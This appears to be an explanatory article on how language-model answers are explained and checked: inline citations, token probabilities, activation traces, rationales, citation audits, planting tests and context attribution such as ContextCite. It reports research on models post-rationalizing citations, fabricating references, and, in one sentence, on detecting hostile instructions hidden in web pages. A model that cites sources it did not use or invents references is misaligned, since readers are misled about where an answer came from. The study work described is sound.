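# Explaining language model outputs with citations, confidence, internal traces, rationales and human review

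## What does it mean to explain a language model's answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models. Users often want to know where an answer came from and whether to believe it. The answer alone gives them little help, because a wrong date can read as fluently as a right one. Several kinds of evidence can accompany an answer. A system can cite sources, report the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or show reasons written by the model. Researchers can examine the numbers inside the network, engineers can log every search, and a person who knows the subject can check the result.

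People use the word "explanation" for citations, confidence estimates, internal traces, rationales and human review, which causes some confusion. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may want reasons to believe it or may want to know what caused the model to produce it, and evidence that helps with one question may be useless for the other.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example small enough to follow from start to finish. The prompt contains a numbered passage, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" It instructs the model to cite the passage as "[1]" if it uses it, and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the passage is irrelevant. Suppose the model replies "Kampala [1]". The reply is true and the passage supports it, but much about the answer is still unexplained.

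### From a prompt to a reply

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then produces its reply one token at a time. At every step it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

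A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling, which is more common, draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Developers can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The system adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution with that token as part of its input. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies, and an explanation of one reply may not apply to another.

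The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at these steps. Suppose the model gave "Kampala" a probability of 0.96 and then "[1]" a probability of 0.90, counting each as one token (both numbers are illustrative). The reply would have a probability of about 0.86. The 0.90 is the probability of writing a citation marker at that point in the text, not the chance that the passage supports the claim or that the model used the passage. Because the model generates the marker by the same procedure as the city's name, Van Dort and Heuss can measure a model's tendency to cite as the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop.

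Between the prompt and the logits lies the computation itself. Most large language models use a design called the Transformer, a stack of layers that keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text so far and updates it at each layer. These vectors are the model's activations. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) sets out the work of one layer as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

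$$O^{(i,\ell)} = I^{(i,\ell)} + a^{(i,\ell)} + m^{(i,\ell)}$$

Here $I$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at token position $i$, and $O$ is the vector that leaves it. The term $a$ comes from attention, which draws on the vectors at position $i$ and every earlier position. The term $m$ comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on position $i$ alone. The passage can therefore affect the answer only through attention, which can carry information from "Kampala" in the passage forward to the position where the reply begins.

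Activations differ from the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. A record of activations therefore belongs to one particular output. Researchers hope to use such records to explain single outputs, although each record consists of many unlabelled numbers.

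### Where the passage comes from

In the Kampala case the experimenters wrote the passage, but in a working system a search usually supplies it. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on RAG describes two stages. First, a search component scores the documents in a collection for relevance to the question and returns the best ones. The system then puts their text in the prompt, and the model uses it to generate an answer. The collection can be the web or a company's own files. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists web search and file search as built-in tools.

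A language model encodes many facts in its weights during training, but those facts stop at the training date and, ideally, don't include private records. Models also get facts wrong, sometimes even when the weights contain the right answer. Retrieval helps with all of this, and displaying the retrieved passage gives readers a chance to catch mistakes.

However, a model given a retrieved passage can still draw on what it learned in training. Uganda's capital appears often in the kind of text that models train on, so a model could very likely produce "Kampala" without the passage. Van Dort and Heuss stress that the answer can be worded identically whether the model took the fact from the document or from its training.

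### Four questions about one reply

A reader given the answer "Kampala [1]" can ask whether it is true, whether the cited source supports it, what caused the model to give it, and whether to rely on it. A small change to the case can change the answer to one of these questions without changing the others.

If the cited passage said only that "Kampala is the largest city in Uganda", the answer that Kampala is the capital would still be true, but the source would not support it. If the passage wrongly named Entebbe as the capital and the model replied "Entebbe [1]", the source would support the claim and would probably have caused it, but the claim would be false. In a third case, the passage correctly names Kampala as the capital, but the model produces the answer entirely from its weights and adds the citation afterwards because the passage happens to match. The answer is then true and supported,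 and only the suggestion that it came from the passage is wrong.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation correctness, also called citation support, from citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the passage backs the claim, and faithful if the model used the passage to produce the claim. Settling on an answer first and then attaching a fitting source is called post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found it to be common in the models it compared. Causation is also a matter of degree. The passage and the model's weights may both push towards the answer "Kampala", in which case there is no clear yes or no to whether the passage caused it.

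A reader who opens a cited passage and sees that it supports the claim may not much care whether the model used it to produce the answer. This matters more to the many readers who never open the source or cannot judge it. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and then cites a document that happens to agree. It also matters to anyone who maintains such a system, because an answer that comes from the weights may stay the same after the document is corrected.

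Whether it is reasonable to rely on an answer depends partly on things outside the answer, such as how often the system is right on similar questions, how much harm an error would do, and how long checking would take. A quiz player can reasonably accept "Kampala" without checking it, but someone preparing a legal filing should open the source even when the model is nearly always right. A person can reasonably rely on an answer that turns out to be wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong answers "overreliance".

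### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation can be judged separately from the answer it explains. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to people, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also includes utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

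In the version of the case where "Kampala" came from the model's weights and the passage had no effect on the answer, someone who asks why the system gave it could get three explanations.

- "Document 1 states that Kampala is the capital." This is plausible and unfaithful. It is also useful to a reader who goes on to open Document 1.
- A complete table of the activations that raised the logit of "Kampala". This could be as faithful as anyone likes, and the person who asked could do nothing with it.
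- "The model learned this in training and did not use the document." This is faithful and easy to follow. It gives a reader nowhere to check the fact, though a developer who wants answers to come from the documents would be glad to have it.

Plausibility also varies with the audience. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that medical terminology may convince a layperson of an explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot. The paper argues for judging a model's explanations of itself by "actionability", which is close to utility, and describes such explanations as questionably faithful yet potentially highly actionable. It later holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and the Kampala case suggests that whether acting on such an explanation is safe depends on the action. A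 reader can safely take "Document 1 states that Kampala is the capital" as a pointer and open the document, but can't safely conclude from it that the system draws its answers from its documents.

Authors use "faithfulness" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process, and Jurafsky and Martin define a hallucination as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. "Entebbe [1]" is unfaithful to the facts, but its citation may still be faithful to the model's decision process.

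It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model's process. Sun notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. With open weights, a researcher can read every activation but must still decide which ones count as the reason for the answer.

There is a trade-off here too. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, formalise a local explanation, meaning an explanation of one output, as a simple function $g$ that imitates the model $f$ for prompts close to the actual prompt $x$:

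$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term penalises $g$ for departing from the model in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$, the second penalises it for being complicated, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to complexity. A higher $\lambda$ makes the explanation easier to understand but somewhat less accurate. The formula suits methods that give each input word an importance score, but not citations or reviewers' verdicts, because neither is an attempt to imitate the model.

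### Six kinds of evidence on Kampala

For the reply "Kampala [1]", the evidence would look like this.

- The citation, "[1]", directs the reader to a sentence to compare with the answer.
- The token probability, 0.96 in the illustration above, measures how strongly the model favoured "Kampala" over other tokens given this prompt; whether such scores match the share of answers that are right is a matter of calibration.
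- An internal trace might show whether activations at "Kampala" in the passage raised the logit of "Kampala" in the reply.
- A rationale would be a sentence from the model such as "The document names Kampala as the capital", which may or may not describe what happened.
- An execution log would record that the system placed Document 1 in the prompt before the model replied, which establishes that the model could have used it.
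- A reviewer's verdict might read "correct, and supported by the passage", from a person who had looked at both the passage and an atlas.

Some of this evidence is easier to get than the rest. Anyone who can ask a follow-up question can get a rationale, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves help other models predict their behaviour. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal could get them with reasoning turned off, but received an empty list when the reply also had to follow a fixed data format. These are users' reports about one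 family of models, and other models may behave differently. Internal traces require full access to the model, so much of the published work uses models with downloadable weights, such as the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of the Kampala experiment.

| Kind of evidence | Question it addresses | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Does a source support the claim? | Any reader who can open the source |
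| Token probability | How strongly did the model favour these tokens? (an indirect sign of truth) | Developers, if the provider returns it; anyone who runs an open model |
| Internal trace | Which parts of the computation caused this output? | The provider, or researchers who have the weights |
| Rationale | What reasons does the model give in words? | Anyone who can prompt the model |
| Execution log | What did the system retrieve, run and place in the prompt? | The system's operator, and those the operator shares it with |
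| Reviewer's verdict | Is the answer true, supported and fit to rely on for this purpose? | Anyone with access to a competent person and that person's time |

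## Does the cited source support the claim?

Anyone can check "Kampala [1]" in a few seconds, because the passage is one sentence long. Citations from commercial systems are much harder to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 113 web addresses per question from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which runs many searches and then writes a long report. Few readers will open them all, and how far they can trust the links depends partly on how the system produced them.

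### How citations get into an answer

The simplest method is to have the model write citations inline, as in the Kampala experiment. Developers can rely on the prompt alone, usually with a couple of worked examples, or train the model further on answers that contain citations. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriCite* that the extra training requires a lot of annotated data, while prompting is sensitive to the choice of examples.

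Software can also add citations after the model has written its answer, by searching a set of passages for the closest match to each sentence and linking to it. This works badly when the model wrote the answer without seeing the passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested it with ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Answering from memory, the model gave 38.3% of the expected short answers, close to the 40.4% it gave with passages in the prompt. But the passages attached afterwards fully supported only 26.7% of its sentences, compared with 73.6% when it had the passages in the prompt and cited them inline. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct but didn't resemble any passage closely enough to match.

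Adding citations after an answer is written works better if the model had the passages when it wrote the answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had a much smaller model, trained for the task, add new ones. The new citations fully supported fewer sentences than the originals (54.8% against 61.4%), but a larger share of the new citations were relevant (65.9% against 58.1%).

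Some systems check whether their sources support the answer before they finish it, or limit what the model can cite. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's deep research agent can only link to pages it has visited, though they couldn't look inside the product to confirm this.

### VeriCite step by step

VeriCite, for example, checks during writing, using an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. The model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 if it doesn't. Given a question and five retrieved passages, VeriCite works as follows.

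1. The language model writes a first answer from all five passages, with citations. The system splits the answer into statements, tests each one against the passages it cites, and deletes those that fail.
2. The language model considers each passage separately and outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether it helps with the question. After a "Yes", it answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model tests these statements too, and software labels the ones that pass with the passage's number.
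3. The language model merges the surviving statements from both steps into one text. Its instructions are to reorder them, cut repetition and combine citations without changing the content.

Qian and colleagues tested this with five open models on four sets of questions. Every model's average citation score was higher than with plain inline citing. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 44.4 to 56.4 out of 100, while average correctness fell slightly, from 26.2 to 25.6. The entailment checks improved the citations but not the accuracy of the answers. When the checks were switched off, Llama 3's citation score on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while its correctness stayed at 41.6.

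With this method, all five models covered fewer of the expected points on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. Llama 3 also did worse on MuSiQue, where an answer depends on facts from several passages, but the two Qwen models did not. Qian and colleagues suspect the second step is the cause, because reading passages one at a time makes them harder to combine. They describe no entailment check on the merged text, so the final rewrite could introduce errors. With Llama 3 on ASQA, the citations fully supported only 81% of the final sentences.

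### Citation recall and precision

These citation scores go back to ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), the benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have full support from their citations. Write $s_i$ for a sentence, $C_i$ for the passages it cites and $\phi$ for the entailment model. Then

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \quad \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1$$

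and 0 otherwise, where "concat" joins the cited passages into one text. A sentence with no citation scores 0.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation $c$ counts as irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

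A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as twice their product divided by their sum.

Suppose a system has two passages. Passage [1] reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and passage [2] reads "Makerere University, in Kampala, opened in 1922". The system writes three sentences.

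| Sentence | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda [1][2]. | 1 | [1] gets 1; [2] gets 0, because [1] is enough without it |
| Uganda's capital is home to Makerere University [1][2]. | 1 | Both get 1, because neither is enough alone |
| The university opened in 1922 and is the largest in the country [2]. | 0 | [2] gets 0, because it gives the date but not the size |

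Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 0.67. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 0.60. F1 is 0.63.

The third sentence gets no credit, although passage [2] supports half of it and the other half may well be true. ALCE's entailment model has no score for partial support, whereas the human raters in the same study could choose "partially supports". Gao and colleagues note that the automatic check therefore gives lower precision. It agreed with the human labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

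The automatic check becomes less reliable when a system uses it to choose its own output. Gao and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On ASQA, the check then gave a recall of 83.9%, while human raters gave 79.3%. Without the selection, the two differed by less than a percentage point. VeriCite has a similar weakness, because it filters statements with TRUE, the same entailment model that ALCE uses for scoring. Some of its gain could come from fitting that model's quirks, but probably not much. When Qian and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the filter on a sample of 200 questions, F1 was 79.2, compared with 80.1 with TRUE.

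A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well.

### Why the unit matters

If the system had split its last sentence into two, "The university opened in 1922 [2]. It is the largest in the country [2]", recall would have risen from 0.67 to 0.75 and precision from 0.60 to 0.67. Splitting the sentence changes the scores without changing the information or the sources, so many audits break answers into single claims before checking them.

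The length of the cited text also matters. A whole web page is more likely than a short passage to contain support for a claim, but readers have to find that support themselves. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages because people can check them more easily.

Even a single cited sentence can include irrelevant text and omit information needed to support the claim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the question of when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The answer is 1981, and an existing method cites the sentence that begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats". Most of that sentence is about the threats, and nothing in it identifies the reef. Chen and colleagues would cite only the opening phrase and an earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef,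 which makes the citation both shorter and sufficient.

Chen and colleagues annotated 800 examples to this standard. One whole sentence was the right citation in only 120. In 280, the sentence also contained irrelevant material, and in 400 the reader needed several separate pieces of text. These proportions are a poor guide to everyday use, since some of the questions came from a dataset built to require facts from several places. Because annotating in this much detail is slow, they had language models generate more training examples and trained another model to filter out the bad ones.

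### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't contain the claim, supports only part of it, or is unreliable. Most audits measure one or two of these failures, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported on whether cited links work at all. They requested the pages that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to 100 research questions. For each dead link, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as stale, meaning that the page had existed and gone offline. Otherwise, they counted it as hallucinated.

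Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links were dead, depending on the model, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate of both. OpenAI's deep research agent had a dead-link rate of 10.1%, but most of its dead links were stale, and only 3.5% of all its links were hallucinated. A second test covered 168,021 links from three models answering expert questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's dead-link rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

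Rao and colleagues seem too confident in calling their hallucination rates lower bounds, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as hallucinated. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and had them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did less well because it kept producing links the checker had already flagged. The checker could not classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

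Medical audits have found much higher rates of fabricated references, and large differences between products. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in neurocritical care, 27% of references from GPT and 50% from Grok were fabricated. Many of the fabricated references had believable authors, recognisable journals and consistent volume and page numbers. *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) compared nine models on surgical information. Grok 3 fabricated 34% of its references, but five models, including Grok 4, fabricated none.

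A reference can also be too vague to look up. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), two reviewers classified every citation that five models gave about a childhood operation. They verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39. Like OpenEvidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines in too little detail to find, a problem that a count of fabrications would miss.

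### Real sources that do not support the claim

The largest recent audit of citation support covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from one US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of them. They divided the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%.

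The researchers' university describes that total of about 11% as an upper limit (WashU, 2026). Their software could not collect everything on sites like Reddit and YouTube, and some pages, such as weather forecasts, may have changed before it saved them. But the remaining 89% includes claims with only broad support, some of which might fail a stricter test for partial support.

The support rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per summary. WashU reports that every claim was supported in 41.9% of summaries. With about 13 claims per summary, that figure would have been only about 22% if unsupported claims were scattered at random. Unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in the same summaries.

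*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and deep research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. A language model judged whether each listed source supported each statement. Checking every pair distinguishes statements that no listed source supports from citations that point to the wrong source on the list. GPT-5's deep research mode did best among the deep research systems, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source and 79.1% of its citations pointing to a source that supported the statement. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the figures were 97.5% and 58.0%.

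The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile, because a statement with an accurate citation has support by definition. The count of unsupported statements leaves out those the judge classed as irrelevant to the question, so perhaps many of the accurate citations were attached to these. The judge's decisions also correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62). The ranking of the systems is probably more dependable than the exact percentages.

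In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, an article on journalism.co.uk, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. "Sourcing problem" is a broad category, which a toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside the study says includes sources that are hard to access and syndicated articles credited to the wrong outlet.

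In August 2026, Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники* relayed a Fox News report on a test of four paid chatbots with 100 political questions. Of the 419 references the chatbots gave, 104 led to pages that didn't exist, and only 46% were valid and supported the claim. If those numbers are right, over a quarter of the references led to real pages but failed in some other way, and a link checker would have missed most of these failures. The article gives few details of the method, so its figures are weaker evidence than the audit of AI Overviews.

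In deep research systems, a claim can lose the support of its source between one step and the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces faulty sentences through three such systems, each of which passes text between several model-driven agents. In two of them, unsupported statements were the most common error at early steps, and citation errors were the most common at later steps. In the third, unsupported statements were the most common error at every step. Checking only the final report would find these errors but not show where they started.

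### When every citation checks out

A claim can be false even when its cited source fully supports it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a web search specialist describes asking Perplexity for industry news. Perplexity gave details of a September 2025 change to Google's ranking system and cited real blog posts that described it, but the posts were AI-generated and the change had never happened. ALCE's citation measures would not have detected the error.

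Choosing better sources would help with this problem, but not with the others. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited by AI Overviews were, on average, more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. But whether a claim had support was largely independent of its source's credibility.

Cited sources can also fully support an answer that leaves out opposing evidence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5's deep research mode scored well on support but gave arguments for only one side on 54.7% of these questions. Citation recall and precision cannot detect this omission because they measure support using only the passages an answer cites.

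Full support doesn't rule out post-rationalization either. When ChatGPT answered from memory in the 2023 test, the software added the citations after the model had finished writing. They fully supported 26.7% of the sentences, even though the model had never been given the passages.

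## Did the cited source produce the answer?

Post-rationalization is harder to detect when a model has the passages in its prompt and writes the citations itself. As in the Kampala case, the reply can read the same and pass the same entailment check whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's weights. A model that only matches words could even cite a passage that lacks the fact. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model knows Germany's capital and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

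Since the reply doesn't show whether a citation is faithful, Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences of faithfulness. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should answer differently or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence on Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took the questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

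1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The experimenters take a short statement that has a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. The experimenters check whether it now cites the doctored passage for that statement.

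The words "Emperor penguin" added to the end of a passage state no fact, so a model that cites passages for their content has no reason to cite the passage because of them. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had judged the passage relevant but left it uncited, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was picked at random. These rates include only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which were 63–70% of the total.

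The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of doctored prompts in which the model cited the planted text, and ordinary prompts contain no such text. The test also assumes that the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they did not verify.

### Heath Ledger and the missing control

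In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight", the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage [1], from the article about him. Passage [4], a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage [4] and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited [4], although passage [1] was still in the prompt.

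The original test had no control. A model might cite a doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan compared each planted run with a run on the same passages without those words:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

In their main variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly, and with greedy decoding the model then repeats its original answer, so the control rate is zero and the raw rate needs no correction. The raw rate was 14.0% on NQ (52 of 371 claims), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and produces longer answers, and they can't tell which difference explains its lower rate.

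The control made a large difference in another variant, where the experimenters planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Planting the words made the model 10 to 21 percentage points less likely to cite the passage anywhere in the new answer. The raw citation rates were 79% to 90%, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization without a control, but the control rate was 100% because the experimenters had selected passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was positive, at 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so citations elsewhere in the answer probably don't explain their 55%.

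The gap between 57% and 14% may be partly due to the citation format. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the doctored passage and still cite the original. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen had to drop the original to cite the doctored passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also offer another explanation for their result. After the planting, the doctored passage does contain the words of the claim, and the prompt tells the model to answer using only the passages, so the model could be following instructions when it cites that passage rather than citing unfaithfully. They have not checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies. It fits the Heath Ledger case poorly, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't include the role, while passage [1] gives the whole fact.

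On either reading, four matching words can be enough to change which passage a model cites. But the test can't show where the answer came from. Qwen may well have taken Ledger's name from passage [1] and then chosen the citation by a separate, cruder process. Van Dort and Heuss examine this possibility with activation patching.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. During that training, software rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model's citation followed the planted words in the main variant.

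| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The only statistically significant difference from the original model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The samples were only large enough to reliably detect changes of about seven points or more, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement.

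The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because none of these rewards depended on the citations. An agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage received full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty whenever a citation follows planted words. That might work, but a model could instead learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage without getting better at citing what it used.

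Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents may cite differently when they search for themselves.

### Removing a passage and running again

Context attribution usually involves removing text and observing the answer, whereas the planting test involves adding text and observing the citation. In the simplest version of context attribution, leave-one-out, the experimenter removes one passage at a time and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls.

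Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Uganda and contains passage [1], "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and passage [2], about coffee exports. All the probabilities here are illustrative. With both passages, the model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.96. Without passage [2] the probability stays at 0.96, and without passage [1] it falls to 0.60, because the model also learned the fact in training. On the logarithmic scale that researchers generally use, the effect of passage [1] is

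$$\ln 0.96 - \ln 0.60 = 0.47$$

and the effect of passage [2] is zero. Passage [1] clearly contributed. But with greedy decoding the model would have answered "Kampala" without it, since 0.60 still beats every alternative.

Now replace the coffee passage with "Uganda's capital, Kampala, lies near Lake Victoria".

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Kampala" |
|---|---|
| [1] and [2] | 0.96 |
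| [1] only | 0.96 |
| [2] only | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

Removing either passage changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Removing both has the same effect as before, 0.47.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. Their method works as follows.

1. Software splits the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It removes each source with a probability of one half and computes the probability $p$ that the model would now give its original answer. It repeats this at least 32 times.
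3. It fits a linear formula to the results, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences in one example.

In the first Kampala prompt, removing passage [1] lowers the left-hand side from 3.18 to 0.41, so the passage gets a weight of 2.77. When both passages state the fact and all four combinations count equally, each gets half that weight, 1.39 (ignoring the effect of LASSO). This is better than zero, but the formula now fits badly. It predicts a probability of 0.75 with neither passage in the prompt, when the true figure is 0.60. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggest holding back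 a few runs to check the formula's predictions.

Tests of the method used two models and covered questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that needed several documents, and news summaries. Removing the sentences the method scored highest generally lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing sentences chosen by simpler methods, such as attention weights or similarity of meaning. The method can also find hostile instructions hidden in a web page. When such an instruction had changed the answer, the method scored it higher than any other source more than 95% of the time.

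ContextCite can miss a source that affects a statement indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may barely affect it. A source that supports a statement can also get a low score because the model could produce the statement without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as unintuitive behaviour. The low score is correct for a method that measures influence, but a reader who wants a source to check would prefer a citation to the supporting source.

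### Copies in real documents

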